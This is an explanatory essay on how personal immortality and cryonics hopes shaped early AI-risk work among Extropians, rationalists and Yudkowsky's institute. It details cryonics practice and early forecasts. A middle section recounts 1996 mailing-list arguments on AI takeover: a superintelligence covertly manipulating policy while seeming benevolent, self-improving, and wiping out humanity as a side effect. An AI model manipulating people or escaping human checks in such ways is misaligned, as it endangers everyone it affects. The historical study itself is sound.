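# Personal immortality and cryonics as motives for AI risk work, and their decline

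## What are cryonics and the Singularity, and which groups brought them to AI risk?

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them. The Singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than people begin to transform the world very quickly. AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many of the people who first worried about it, in the 1990s and 2000s, hoped that well-designed superintelligent machines would end ageing and death, including their own, and some bought cryonics contracts in case the machines came too late. From about 2010 effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time, took up the same work and argued for it on behalf of everyone who might ever live.

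### How cryonics works

Cryonics reached the public in 1964, when Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, published *The Prospect of Immortality*. Biologists had already hatched chicks using sperm that had been frozen and thawed, and Ettinger thought that preserving a whole body was largely a matter of scale. Cold slows chemical reactions. *Brain Freeze* (Song and Dever, 2025) estimates that at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, changes that normally take one second would take 48 days. Aurelia Song co-founded Nectome, which develops its own preservation method, so she has both expertise and a stake in the subject.

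The Cryonics Society of California preserved the first person, the psychology professor James Bedford, in 1967. It relied on relatives to pay for ongoing refrigeration, and most stopped after a year or two. The society folded, and all its patients except Bedford thawed. *History* (Chamberlain and Chamberlain, 2004) dates the thawing to 1976. By then the Chamberlains had left the society and, in 1972, founded the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, now one of the largest providers. Alcor and its contemporaries asked for full payment in advance, which is still the rule.

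To join Alcor in 2022, applicants paid $90, signed contracts, arranged funding and received emergency tags to wear. Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026) puts the price at roughly $220,000 for a whole body or $80,000 for a head alone, plus dues of $100 a month or more. Most members don't have that much money saved, so they buy a life insurance policy that names Alcor as the beneficiary. When they die, the insurer pays Alcor, which covers the cost of storage from the interest. Premiums rise with age, and Alcor advises people in its *FAQ* to join young, before illness makes them uninsurable.

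Cryopreservation can begin only after a doctor or nurse has pronounced legal death because, according to Alcor, it is not available as an elective medical procedure. When a member is close to death, a team waits nearby around the clock. After the pronouncement, the team puts the patient in an ice bath, restarts circulation with a mechanical chest compressor and injects drugs against clotting and brain injury. Alcor says these steps are meant to keep the brain viable, not to resuscitate the patient. If the death occurs far from Alcor's building in Arizona, the team may also replace the blood with a cold organ-preservation solution for the journey.

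In Arizona, a surgeon connects the patient's major blood vessels to a pump, and over about three hours staff raise the concentration of a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, to roughly 60%. At that level, the remaining water hardens into a glass as it cools instead of forming ice crystals, which would crush and tear the tissue. Cryobiologists call this vitrification. Cold nitrogen gas takes about three more hours to cool the patient below −124 °C, where the glass sets, and then two weeks to reach −196 °C. The patient then stays in a vacuum-insulated tank of liquid nitrogen, which staff top up every few weeks.

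Many cases fall well short of this. Large organs tend to crack as they cool below the point where the glass sets. When a member dies suddenly or alone, hours may pass before anyone calls Alcor, which may then have to pack the body in dry ice without cryoprotectant. Alcor itself describes this treatment as devastating to cell structures. Song's experiments on rats and mice suggest that there is little time to act, since parts of the brain never received the chemicals unless her pumps started within 12 minutes of death.

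The last stage is revival, which nobody has achieved in a human and nobody knows how to do. Advocates imagine either microscopic machines that repair the body molecule by molecule or a computer reconstruction of the mind from the preserved brain. The best recent laboratory result is in brain tissue. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) describes slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that were cooled to a glassy state and kept cold for up to a week. After rewarming, the slices again produced near-normal electrical responses, including the lasting strengthening of connections that neuroscientists associate with learning. But the slices were a third of a millimetre thick and cooled at an estimated 130 °C per second, whereas cooling a human patient takes hours. Michael Hendricks,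 a neurobiologist at McGill University, told Observer that he could count on one hand the neuroscientists who take cryonics seriously.

The usual argument for signing up for cryonics does not depend on good odds. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and prominent cryonicist, popularised it as a small table, which appears in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (2011), a collection of answers by Krieger, Forste, Presson and colleagues. In the table, a person lives if they signed up and cryonics works, and dies in every other case. The owner of the website that hosts the collection noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the possible gain is unlimited. Merkle's table leaves out the price and the probability of success. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny would sensibly spend $80,000 only if they valued more life for themselves very highly,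 so sign-ups look like good evidence of a wish for personal survival.

### Life extension, uploading and the Singularity

Cryonics was always a fallback for people who would rather not die at all. Life extension, which is medical research meant to slow, stop or reverse ageing, aims directly at avoiding death. Retro Biosciences, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has backed, hopes to add ten years to human life, while the Extropians of the 1990s accepted no upper limit on lifespan.

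Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Krieger and colleagues reason that if memory and identity lie in the connections between neurons, then an exact enough computer model of those connections should have the same personality as the original. They also describe a gradual version, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time and the person never loses consciousness. Philosophers have long disputed whether the result would be the same person or only a copy, which matters to anyone who hopes to survive this way.

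Extropian writers used "the Singularity" to mean either the moment in history when technology advances fastest or, in a sense they attributed to the novelist Vernor Vinge, a point beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. To estimate a date, they put the brain's capacity at 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second, based on 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at up to 1,000 times a second. In 1998, hiring one engineer cost as much as about 100 personal computers, which together could process some 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, or 50,000 times less than the brain. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years. They reported that the most common guess was about 2035.

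The arithmetic is crude, since it treats intelligence as raw speed, but it suggested that the Singularity could happen within a reader's lifetime. Someone aged 30 in 1998 would be 67 in 2035. They could reasonably hope to see it but might just miss it, and a cryonics policy makes most sense in that situation. The cryonics plan also needed a future civilisation with the technology to repair the dead, which the Singularity would provide.

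A machine powerful enough to cure ageing could also do enormous harm if its goals conflicted with human survival. The term "AI risk" covers lesser harms too, but the groups described here were mainly concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

### Four overlapping groups

The Extropians were a libertarian, technology-minded movement that sought unlimited lifespan and intelligence. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, who used the pen name T.O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. *Next Steps*, the letter announcing the closure of their Extropy Institute in 2006, dates the institute's formation to 1990, and an e-mail list followed in 1991. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists extending life and developing artificial intelligence among the goals the institute served. More also founded a British cryonics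 organisation (Goertzel, 2010, *Ben Goertzel Interviews Max More*), and Krieger and colleagues write that many Extropians had arranged to be cryonically suspended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mostly self-educated writer on AI, came out of this circle. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute's first purpose was to bring about superintelligent AI. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its turn to the dangers to 2005, but the change was more gradual, since Yudkowsky had already published work in 2001 on how to make such a machine safe. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason for the new name, explaining that Singularity University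 had bought its annual conference and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion.

The rationalists are the community around two blogs about clear thinking. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about uploading in *Extropy*, started Overcoming Bias in 2006 with Yudkowsky as a main contributor. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009. AI risk and cryonics were regular subjects there.

Effective altruism began separately, around charity evaluators and Giving What We Can, which Oxford philosophers founded in 2009 to encourage people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty. The movement got its name in 2011. Many rationalists joined, and its money soon reached Yudkowsky's institute. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists more than $14.7 million by July 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, and over $670,000 from Effective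 Altruism Funds. The four groups therefore overlapped rather than replacing one another. Yudkowsky, for example, was on the Extropians' e-mail list, and effective altruists later funded his institute.

### Three motives for the same work

A person can work on AI risk for their own sake, because they hope AI will help them live much longer or do not want it to kill them. Others work for the sake of everyone alive now. Philosophers call the matching ethical view person-affecting. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill some eight billion people, but the absence of later generations is no further loss because it deprives nobody who exists. A third motive is impartial concern for everyone who could ever live, with no extra weight given to oneself or to people alive now. On that view, the loss of humanity's future is by far the worst part of extinction.

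People with these different motives all want to prevent AI from killing everyone, but they disagree about how long to wait before building it. For example, a 60-year-old researcher might have to decide whether to support a ten-year delay in building superintelligent AI. Suppose, for illustration, that building it now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, that it ends ageing for everyone still alive if it goes well, and that she has a 15% chance of dying from ordinary causes within ten years. The equivalent chance for the world's population is about 7%, based on some 60 million deaths a year.

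| What she cares about | Build now | Wait ten years, risk falls to 10% | Wait ten years, risk falls to 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own chance of surviving | 80% | 77% | 69% |
| The average chance for people alive today | 80% | 84% | 75% |
| The chance that humanity has a future | 80% | 90% | 81% |

If the delay halves the risk, only her self-interest favours building now. If it removes only one percentage point, concern for people alive today also favours building now, and only the impartial motive still favours waiting. A researcher of 25, with perhaps a 2% chance of dying in the decade, would support the delay that halves the risk on selfish grounds. The 60-year-old might too if she had a cryonics contract and put the chance of eventual revival, given that the AI turned out well, above about 26%, though no experiment can yet support such an estimate.

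Real researchers rarely face such a clear choice, and most of what they do to make AI safer would serve all three motives equally. That leaves their own explanations, which are weak evidence because people choose reasons to suit their audience. A researcher asking for money from donors who care about future generations has little reason to mention a wish to live for centuries, while among Extropians that wish was respectable. People also hold several motives at once and do not always know which one is driving them.

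People who say they intend to be cryopreserved may do nothing to arrange it. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, questioned 1,478 people recruited through classified advertisements. About 6% said they intended to be cryopreserved, but 81% of that group had done nothing to formalise the intention. The researchers work for a foundation that promotes cryopreservation, and the respondents were younger and poorer than Americans in general, but neither fact would explain so wide a gap.

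Actions are better evidence, but they also need interpreting. Gillett and colleagues found no link between fear of death and interest in cryonics, though interest was weakly associated with wanting to see the future and wanting a longer life. Cancelling a cryonics contract doesn't always mean losing interest, either. Song, who had dreamed as a child of ways to keep people from dying, joined Alcor in her twenties. In 2016 a mentor of hers died, and days passed before Alcor recovered the body. She then examined tissue from another brain, preserved after a similar delay, under an electron microscope, saw that its synapses were ruined, and cancelled her membership. Anyone judging by Alcor's membership count would have concluded that she had lost interest, but she was making brain preservation her career.

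## What did the Extropians hope superintelligent machines would do for them?

The Extropians hoped that advanced machines would end ageing, repair people who had died too early to benefit, and make everyone else far more intelligent. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), the movement's statement of shared beliefs, gives the fullest account. Max More, who revised it over more than a decade, wanted an unlimited lifespan and an end to political and biological limits on what people could become. To conquer death, he proposed research on ageing, with cryonics (which he called biostasis) as an interim measure and uploading as a longer-term possibility. He thought people would eventually merge with their machines and become "posthumans" who might never die.

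Individual members imagined their own lives after uploading. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, McClellan (1995) interviewed a young man in Los Angeles who called himself Jay Prime Positive about the body he wanted once he had uploaded.

More's wording became less self-centred over time. In the 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted, he sought "personal power" and "infinite existence". By 1996 he had changed "personal power" to "effectiveness". The 2003 text, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, has an "open-ended lifespan" and progress for people "as individuals, as organizations, and as a species". More kept the wish for a very long life in every revision, but he had added language about the whole species before effective altruism existed. He may simply have wanted to sound more respectable, since McClellan's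 article had presented his movement to British readers as a cult.

### Why revival seemed to need advanced AI

Extropians thought that both the damage from whatever killed cryonics patients and the damage from freezing them could be repaired. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* bases its case for cryonics on microscope studies of tissue frozen with the methods of the time. Most of the damage was large cracks between cells, and the two sides of each crack still matched like jigsaw pieces. A machine that could place individual molecules might therefore close the cracks and then deal with the original illness. This reasoning applies only to patients who were treated promptly, since Song found that a long delay ruins the synapses themselves.

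Krieger and colleagues imagined robots small enough to enter a cell and mend its proteins and DNA, each with the computing power of a mainframe. Nobody could build such robots in the 1990s, and nobody can now. The idea came from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* proposed nanotechnology, machinery that builds and repairs things atom by atom.

A robot inside a damaged brain would also have to know where each displaced molecule belonged. Working that out for a whole brain is an enormous inference problem, so Drexler's plan relied on artificial intelligence. As Gizmodo's *The most significant futurists of the past 50 years* summarises it, an advanced AI would direct large numbers of molecular robots as they rebuilt a thawed patient. Gizmodo calls the technique viable, but nobody has tried it.

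Uploading would avoid the need to repair the body, since a computer could in principle work out the brain's original wiring from a scan of the damaged brain. But it required an extremely detailed scan and a computer powerful enough to run the result, and the FAQ predicted that nanotechnology would provide both.

Superintelligence would speed up all of this. Human engineers might take centuries to design molecular machines, but a machine much cleverer than them might take years. But the FAQ's answer on nanotechnology gives ten years as the earliest date and 20 or 25 as the author's own guess, well before 2035, the date Extropians most often guessed for the Singularity. Some of them expected nanotechnology to cause the Singularity. So a cryonicist could hope that human engineers would manage revival by themselves, even if superintelligence would get there faster.

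A frozen person had two reasons to care about that route. The first was the risk of a long wait. A brain in liquid nitrogen hardly changes, but the organisation looking after it can fail, as the Cryonics Society of California did. If, for illustration, a provider had a 1% chance of failing each year, a patient frozen in 1998 would have a 69% chance of still being in storage in 2035. Ralph Merkle joked that the proper clinical trial of cryonics was to freeze a group of patients, wait 150 years and see how many could be revived, with people who were not frozen as the control group. At the same failure rate, only 22% of his patients would still be in storage by then.

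The second reason was the character of whatever intelligence ended up in charge. Living people might hide from a hostile machine or bargain with an indifferent one, but a frozen patient can do neither. A machine that simply left people alone would not be enough either, because somebody has to want to revive the patients. Extropians relied on contracts and money invested in advance, which assumes that a world run by superintelligent machines would still honour the contracts of people who had died.

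### Three members who acted on the hope

More made cryonics his career. His British organisation, first called Mizar, became Alcor-UK, according to Goertzel. He was president and chief executive of Alcor by the time he and Natasha Vita-More (2013) published the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, and he said in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that he had run Alcor for a decade. He had written about death since the early days of his magazine. Issue 4 included his "What's Wrong With Death?", under his original surname, O'Connor, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*. The last issue included his article "The Heat Death of Timothy Leary". Leary, a psychologist and advocate of psychedelic drugs, had planned to be frozen but changed his mind before he died in 1996.

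Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote for *Extropy* about electronic cash and later received the first Bitcoin transaction. In 2009 doctors told him he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He died in August 2014, aged 58, and Alcor preserved him.

In 1994 Robin Hanson argued in *Extropy* that uploaded human minds might arrive before anyone learned to write an intelligent program from scratch, in which case the first superhuman machines would be copies of people. From 2008 he urged readers of Overcoming Bias to sign up for cryonics, as he had done, and in 2010 The New York Times Magazine described how much his wife, a hospice worker, disliked his plan to be frozen.

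All three did much more than state an intention, so their wish to survive looks sincere. But none of them made AI safety his main work, and the sharpest warnings on the Extropians' mailing list came from other members, including Nick Bostrom, who later became the best-known philosopher of existential risk. British newspapers reported in 2013 that he had signed up to be frozen too, so people who wanted to be frozen could be either hopeful or worried about AI.

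### How the forecasts turned out

In 1995 *Extropy* published "Future Forecasts", in which seven people estimated when various technologies would arrive. They were Drexler, More, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Alcor's president Stephen Bridge, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo, and the futurist FM-2030. The forecasts covered indefinite biological lifespans and machines that would reproduce by consuming asteroids, neither of which exists in 2026. FM-2030 had chosen his name because he expected to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He died in 2000, and Alcor preserved him.

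The same circle's predictions about medicine and molecular machinery did badly. In 1988, Mike Darwin and Steve Harris, a doctor who also wrote for *Extropy*, predicted what medicine would be like in 2008. Most of their predictions failed because progress was slower than they expected. The FAQ's longest estimate for nanotechnology was 25 years. Even counting from 1998, the year of the FAQ's computer figures, that period ended in 2023, and no machine could yet build whatever its owner wanted atom by atom.

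The forecasts about AI have held up better. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. Giulio Prisco, who met More through the mailing list in the late 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* that he used to find the era's timelines unrealistically optimistic, but that recent progress in AI had made him much more hopeful. The FAQ predicted that molecular repair would come first and the Singularity a decade or more later. If AI arrives first, people in storage will depend on it more than the Extropians thought, and they will face its dangers before any other technology can revive them.

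The Extropians predicted dates that they could hope to live to see. More will be 71 in 2035 and Hanson 76, while Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030. These dates fit a pattern that the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, that most hopeful predictions about technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. He named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist who had noticed the habit among colleagues hoping to upload their minds, and the journalist Joel Garreau. But Kelly had not tested his idea on many predictions, and the fit proves little, since almost any date before 2040 lay within the expected lifetime of someone who was 30 in 1995. Cryonicists also had less need for wishful dates, because they planned to be cryopreserved if the technology came late.

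### The 1996 argument about dangerous AI

On 3 September 1996, members of the mailing list argued about whether a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Hanson had said that if an AI misbehaved, the police would hunt it down. Bostrom (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, accepted something like this for a machine only a little cleverer than a brilliant human. He argued that its operators could switch it off, and that even if it ran a banking system, the losses would fall well short of total destruction.

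Bostrom was more worried about a machine a million times faster than a human brain. It might discover patterns in how societies behave that looked like coincidences to everyone else. It could then shift public attitudes and policy through reasonable-sounding suggestions, while seeming to care about people's welfare. How much manipulation it would need depended on how close society already was to a disaster, such as the accidental creation of a deadly virus in a medical experiment, or growing hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that a single malicious machine of this kind could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

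Three people replied within about seven hours. Hanson (1996) agreed that one hostile superintelligence far ahead of everyone else would have people at its mercy, but said the same was true of anyone with vastly superior technology. He did not expect any AI to get far ahead of the others, so the AIs could police each other. Dan Clemmensen (1996) thought Bostrom had underestimated the danger. He argued that a moderately inventive AI could add computing power to itself and use the extra intelligence to find further improvements, so it could destroy humanity in weeks. He thought it probably would, even if only as a side effect of other plans, unless actively preserving humanity was one of its goals.

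Eric Watt Forste (1996), who had helped to write the FAQ, doubted that a superintelligence would go on wanting to destroy people. He argued that most of its other projects would go better with human cooperation, so a destructive urge would lose out to them, just as bloodlust in people usually loses out to their desire for money, sex or influence. He admitted he might be "an ostrich about this" and asked for counterarguments. Clemmensen had already supplied one, that a machine could destroy people as a side effect, without any urge to do so.

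The next day Bostrom took up Hanson's point about policing. The first AI to use nanotechnology, he argued, might win before anyone else realised a contest had begun. Even if progress was slow, later AIs would in effect be the first one's offspring and might inherit its values, so they could not be trusted to restrain it. He then listed three ways the first AI might turn out badly. Its builders could make a mistake. They could be bad people, with military or commercial aims, who would pass on their own values. Or sufficiently intelligent beings might converge on the same values and conclude that it was best to annihilate humans, in which case, he wrote, "we should perhaps let it happen?"

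Hanson and Bostrom mainly disagreed about whether one AI could pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson expected that none would, and anyone who agreed with him had no particular reason to work on making a single machine safe. Other members took the danger less seriously. In December 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *SI: Unimaginative extrapolations*, dismissed another member's worry that an AI with an IQ of 1,600 might start Armageddon out of annoyance with people. These messages are a tiny sample of an archive that now holds about 256,000, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. They show that members knew the main arguments by 1996, but not how much the average member worried.

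### Whose death did they fear?

The four men in the September exchange wrote about humanity and human civilisation, and none of them mentioned his own death, his cryonics arrangements or the generations who would never be born. Clemmensen came closest to concern for everyone alive, because he hoped for a superintelligence that would preserve humanity or, better, uplift all humans. Bostrom's question about letting it happen suggests a motive other than self-interest, since it treats human survival, including his own, as something that a better set of values might outweigh. He may have meant it partly as a provocation, but someone whose main concern was to stay alive would be unlikely to ask it.

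Personal survival was therefore prominent among the Extropians' hopes but almost absent from their stated fears. They may have thought it too obvious to mention that a machine that annihilated humanity would kill the members of the list. Or, because they expected to live for thousands of years, they may have had little reason to separate their own interests from those of the future. More wrote that game theory and related fields encouraged the long-term thinking suited to people who seek an unlimited lifespan, and that longer lives would restrain recklessness. Someone who shared his hopes would personally lose the distant future if humanity died out. Self-interest could then support the same caution as concern for later generations, but only in people who really expected to live that long.

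### Why few Extropians worked on AI safety

Extropian principles discouraged organised caution. More denied that experts could control a complex economy or society, and regarded coercion as unacceptable even "for the good of the whole". He trusted free markets, in which order emerges from many independent decisions. Hanson similarly predicted that AIs would keep each other in check, though he did not appeal to the principles. More softened this part of the creed in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998) by replacing "spontaneous order" with "open society". He still opposed the precautionary principle, which holds back new technologies until they are shown to be safe, and proposed a "proactionary principle" to counter it.

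Optimism was also a matter of principle. More asked Extropians to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, and he attacked "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He was criticising environmentalists, but a warning about killer machines would have sounded much the same to his readers. He did favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so the creed left room for safety work, but it gave more space to keeping up the pace of progress.

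That emphasis made sense to people who expected technology to save their lives, because every year of delay meant more deaths from ageing. Some still argue this way. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a recent debate among More, Vita-More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants stressed the existential risk of not building it.

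Extropians who worried about superintelligence had little to work on in 1996. No AI system was close to the kind Bostrom described, and the Extropy Institute had no money for research. More recalled in his comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students had started the institute with no money. Clemmensen ended his message by saying that he was still trying to work out how transhumanists, the wider group who wanted technology to carry people beyond human limits, could help give a superintelligence the goal of preserving humanity. Forste replied that evening and Bostrom the next day, but neither offered him a method.

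## Did the first Friendly AI researchers work for their own survival?

Judging by what they wrote, the first Friendly AI researchers worked mainly to save everyone then alive, and hoped to be among the survivors. Most of the evidence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made a career of a problem Clemmensen had left open in 1996, how to give a superintelligence the goal of preserving humanity. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine that reliably benefits people. Between 1996 and 2004 he explained his reasons many times, most often citing the 150,000 people who die every day. He wrote more about his grandparents and his brother than about his own death, and in a few early passages he accepted that superintelligent machines might kill everyone, including him. Some of his supporters were more open about wanting to live.

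He wrote most of this for the Extropians and the mailing lists that grew up around them, where he had little reason to hide a wish to live forever. His altruistic explanations therefore deserve more trust than they would in a grant application. But he had some reason to sound heroic, because as a young man he could win admiration by saying he was ready to die for the future.

### The dream of immortality

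In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on his website. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, told the Extropians' list that it contained an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!", and explained why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity.

Yudkowsky's essay opened with a calculation that he kept in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) and that Papworth (2005) later copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once machines as fast as the human brain do the engineering, the first doubling still takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The endless series adds up to four years. He expected computers to match the brain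 in 2021, which would put the Singularity at about 2025, ten years earlier than the usual Extropian guess. "But personally," he added, "I'd like to do it sooner."

His age doesn't explain the hurry, since he would be only about 45 in 2025, and an American boy of 17 had roughly a 5% chance of dying before then. In the essay's best-known passage he said he had had enough of disease, old age, dictatorships and a planet on which 150,000 people die each day. This is the motive of helping people who already exist, although he also said he had had enough of mortality itself, which would include his own.

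Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote more frankly about what he had wanted. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* recalls how he grew up with a popular book about transhumanists and hoped to upload his mind, walk through the worlds of his favourite novels, build a planet and explore the galaxy with "effective immortality". Then he read a paragraph by Vernor Vinge about the Singularity and knew at once how he would spend his life. Even so, when he wrote his essay a few months later, he was sure that superintelligent machines would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become a superintelligence himself. This is the clearest passage about his own survival in his early writing, but he included it to show how far he had let his wishes shape his beliefs.

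By 1998 Yudkowsky thought that an ethical superintelligence might still take people apart for their atoms because that was efficient. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, his family and the whole human race. He wrote that it made little difference to his dedication to the Singularity whether the chance of such an outcome was 0% or 90%. He asked whether it would be "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and pointed out that every earlier generation had died too. Bostrom had asked much the same question on the same list in 1996. Yudkowsky's argument is an extreme form of impartial concern, because it gives human beings no priority over the machines that might replace them. A selfish person could conceivably have been just as dedicated, but for a different reason: old age would otherwise kill him for certain, so even a 10% chance of endless life might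 look like a good bet.

In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the mailing list that he wanted to serve "the ultimate good", whatever it was. He hoped it would turn out to be endless growth for every human being, which would include him, and joked that he wouldn't object to a few thousand years of physical pleasure beforehand. So he put duty first and treated his own immortality as something he might be lucky enough to get.

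### Why he was in a hurry

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. Companies would then build an industry on it by selling tools that help programmers find mistakes in their code. A non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final stage. He wanted the work finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

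The Extropians hoped that molecular machines would repair frozen patients, but Yudkowsky expected the same technology to cause a war that could destroy all life on Earth. That made nanotechnology the deadline for building a superintelligence, which could prevent the war if it arrived first. This argument fits all three motives equally well, since such a war would kill him and everyone else alive and leave no later generations.

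His definition of failure is more revealing. He defined it as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so ruled out the Singularity for good. A war with billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". Someone who cared only about people now alive would hardly see the deaths of billions as a partial failure. Treating extinction as so much worse than other disasters is typical of the impartial motive, and philosophers of existential risk later made the same distinction. However, Yudkowsky did not mention future generations here, only the loss of the Singularity.

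Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, considered whether people ought to put off building superintelligence until a later generation, supposing that they could. He had three objections:

- Delay would not change the basic choice, because sooner or later somebody would build either a superintelligence or a weapon capable of ending civilisation.
- It would condemn many people now living to die of old age.
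- Enforcing it would take coercion, and that would drive the technology into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

His second objection was that he wanted to save people who were already alive. They included his four living grandparents, whom he wanted to keep "right up to Apotheosis", his name for the endless growth he hoped for. If a superintelligence ended all death, building it in 2010 rather than 2025 would have saved more than 800 million people. An American man of his age had only about a 3% chance of dying over those 15 years.

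The first objection matters at least as much, because the three motives conflict only if delay makes success more likely. In 2000 Yudkowsky did not think it would, so he never had to say how many living people he would let die to protect the future.

He rejected a ban on nanotechnology for similar reasons, although he expected the technology to cause a war. He argued that outlaws would develop it anyway, and that politicians who had learned to regulate one technology would soon regulate AI. He traced this attitude to the libertarian ideas that Singularitarians had inherited from the Extropians.

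### Room for selfish reasons

A Singularitarian, as Yudkowsky used the word, was someone who worked to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. His definition required that the Singularity be for everybody, but it did not require altruism. "You can be in it for the godhood," he wrote, as long as you believed godhood was available to everyone else too. Even someone who expected the machines to exterminate humanity could qualify, as long as they expected to die too.

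He compared this with libertarianism. A libertarian wants liberty for a whole society, whether out of principle or because a free society suits him. Someone who wanted liberty only for himself might as easily support a dictatorship. Similarly, a person who thought the first uploaded human would rule the universe, and hoped to be that human, was not a Singularitarian. The same was true of anyone who would consider a Singularity a failure because somebody else had achieved it.

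This is good evidence that his audience included people with selfish motives and that he wanted to recruit them. He told newcomers that he was avoiding any criticism of selfishness because several transhumanist philosophies were fundamentally selfish, though he thought this selfishness was part of an overreaction against communism. His rule let such people keep their motives, including the wish to live for ever, but required them to work for a result that would benefit everyone.

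Yudkowsky did not place himself in that group. He wrote that he got into this work because he wanted to "heal this planet", and he listed child abuse, illiteracy, poverty, torture and tyranny alongside old age and death. Few of these threatened him personally, as a young man in the United States. The one personal reward he admitted to was that he no longer felt the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffered.

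These passages come from a public statement meant to attract supporters, so Yudkowsky had reason to present himself well. But he made the same point in passing in December 2001. He had said he intended to keep his grandparents alive, and another member of the Extropians' list asked whether his concern stopped at his own family. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Thoughts on death* that each of the 150,000 people who died every day was just as real. He had mentioned his grandparents because he was writing to people in mourning, and an example he felt strongly about would reach them better than statistics.

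### From speed to safety

The founders of the Singularity Institute meant to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and their first change of strategy was intended to get there faster. Yudkowsky added a note to his plan saying that the institute no longer needed an AI industry and did not intend to use open-source methods. He now thought that a small private team might do the job with fewer resources.

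Yudkowsky's views on safety were changing at the same time. He had once assumed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and act on it, so its builders needed only to make it intelligent, as soon as possible. In 1998 he gave up the assumption that an ethical machine would necessarily spare people. When he revised the Singularitarian Principles in April 2001, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be highly ethical, but he called it "unknown" whether its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. He wrote that there might not even be an objective morality for it to discover, in which case he would choose endless growth for everyone as the meaning of life.

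The reason for the turn was that if a machine's values don't follow from its intelligence, they depend on how people build it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) therefore treated benevolence as a design problem and described the goals and mental structure a benevolent machine would need. He noted that an AI's psychology would differ from a human's in ways its designers could partly decide. On this new view, a careless builder who hurried might kill everyone, whereas the old view had considered such haste harmless.

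The turn was incomplete in 2001. The same revised Principles still contained the advice to create the Singularity as fast as possible, and a passage on the "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction. He wrote that even if people knew any superintelligence would exterminate them, building one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, since dying while creating something better was less pointless than dying of old age. No one working for his own survival, or for that of people now alive, could accept this.

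Yudkowsky later argued for caution more fully. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and knows what the pill would lead him to do. A mind able to rewrite itself would likewise usually keep its original goals, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the future of all intelligence descended from Earth. Bostrom had suggested in 1996 that later AIs might inherit the first one's values, and Yudkowsky now made the problem his research programme. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that he had once wanted to start by 2010. In a LessWrong discussion, *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, a first-person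 remark that is evidently his dismisses anything from before about 2003 as "me as a kid".

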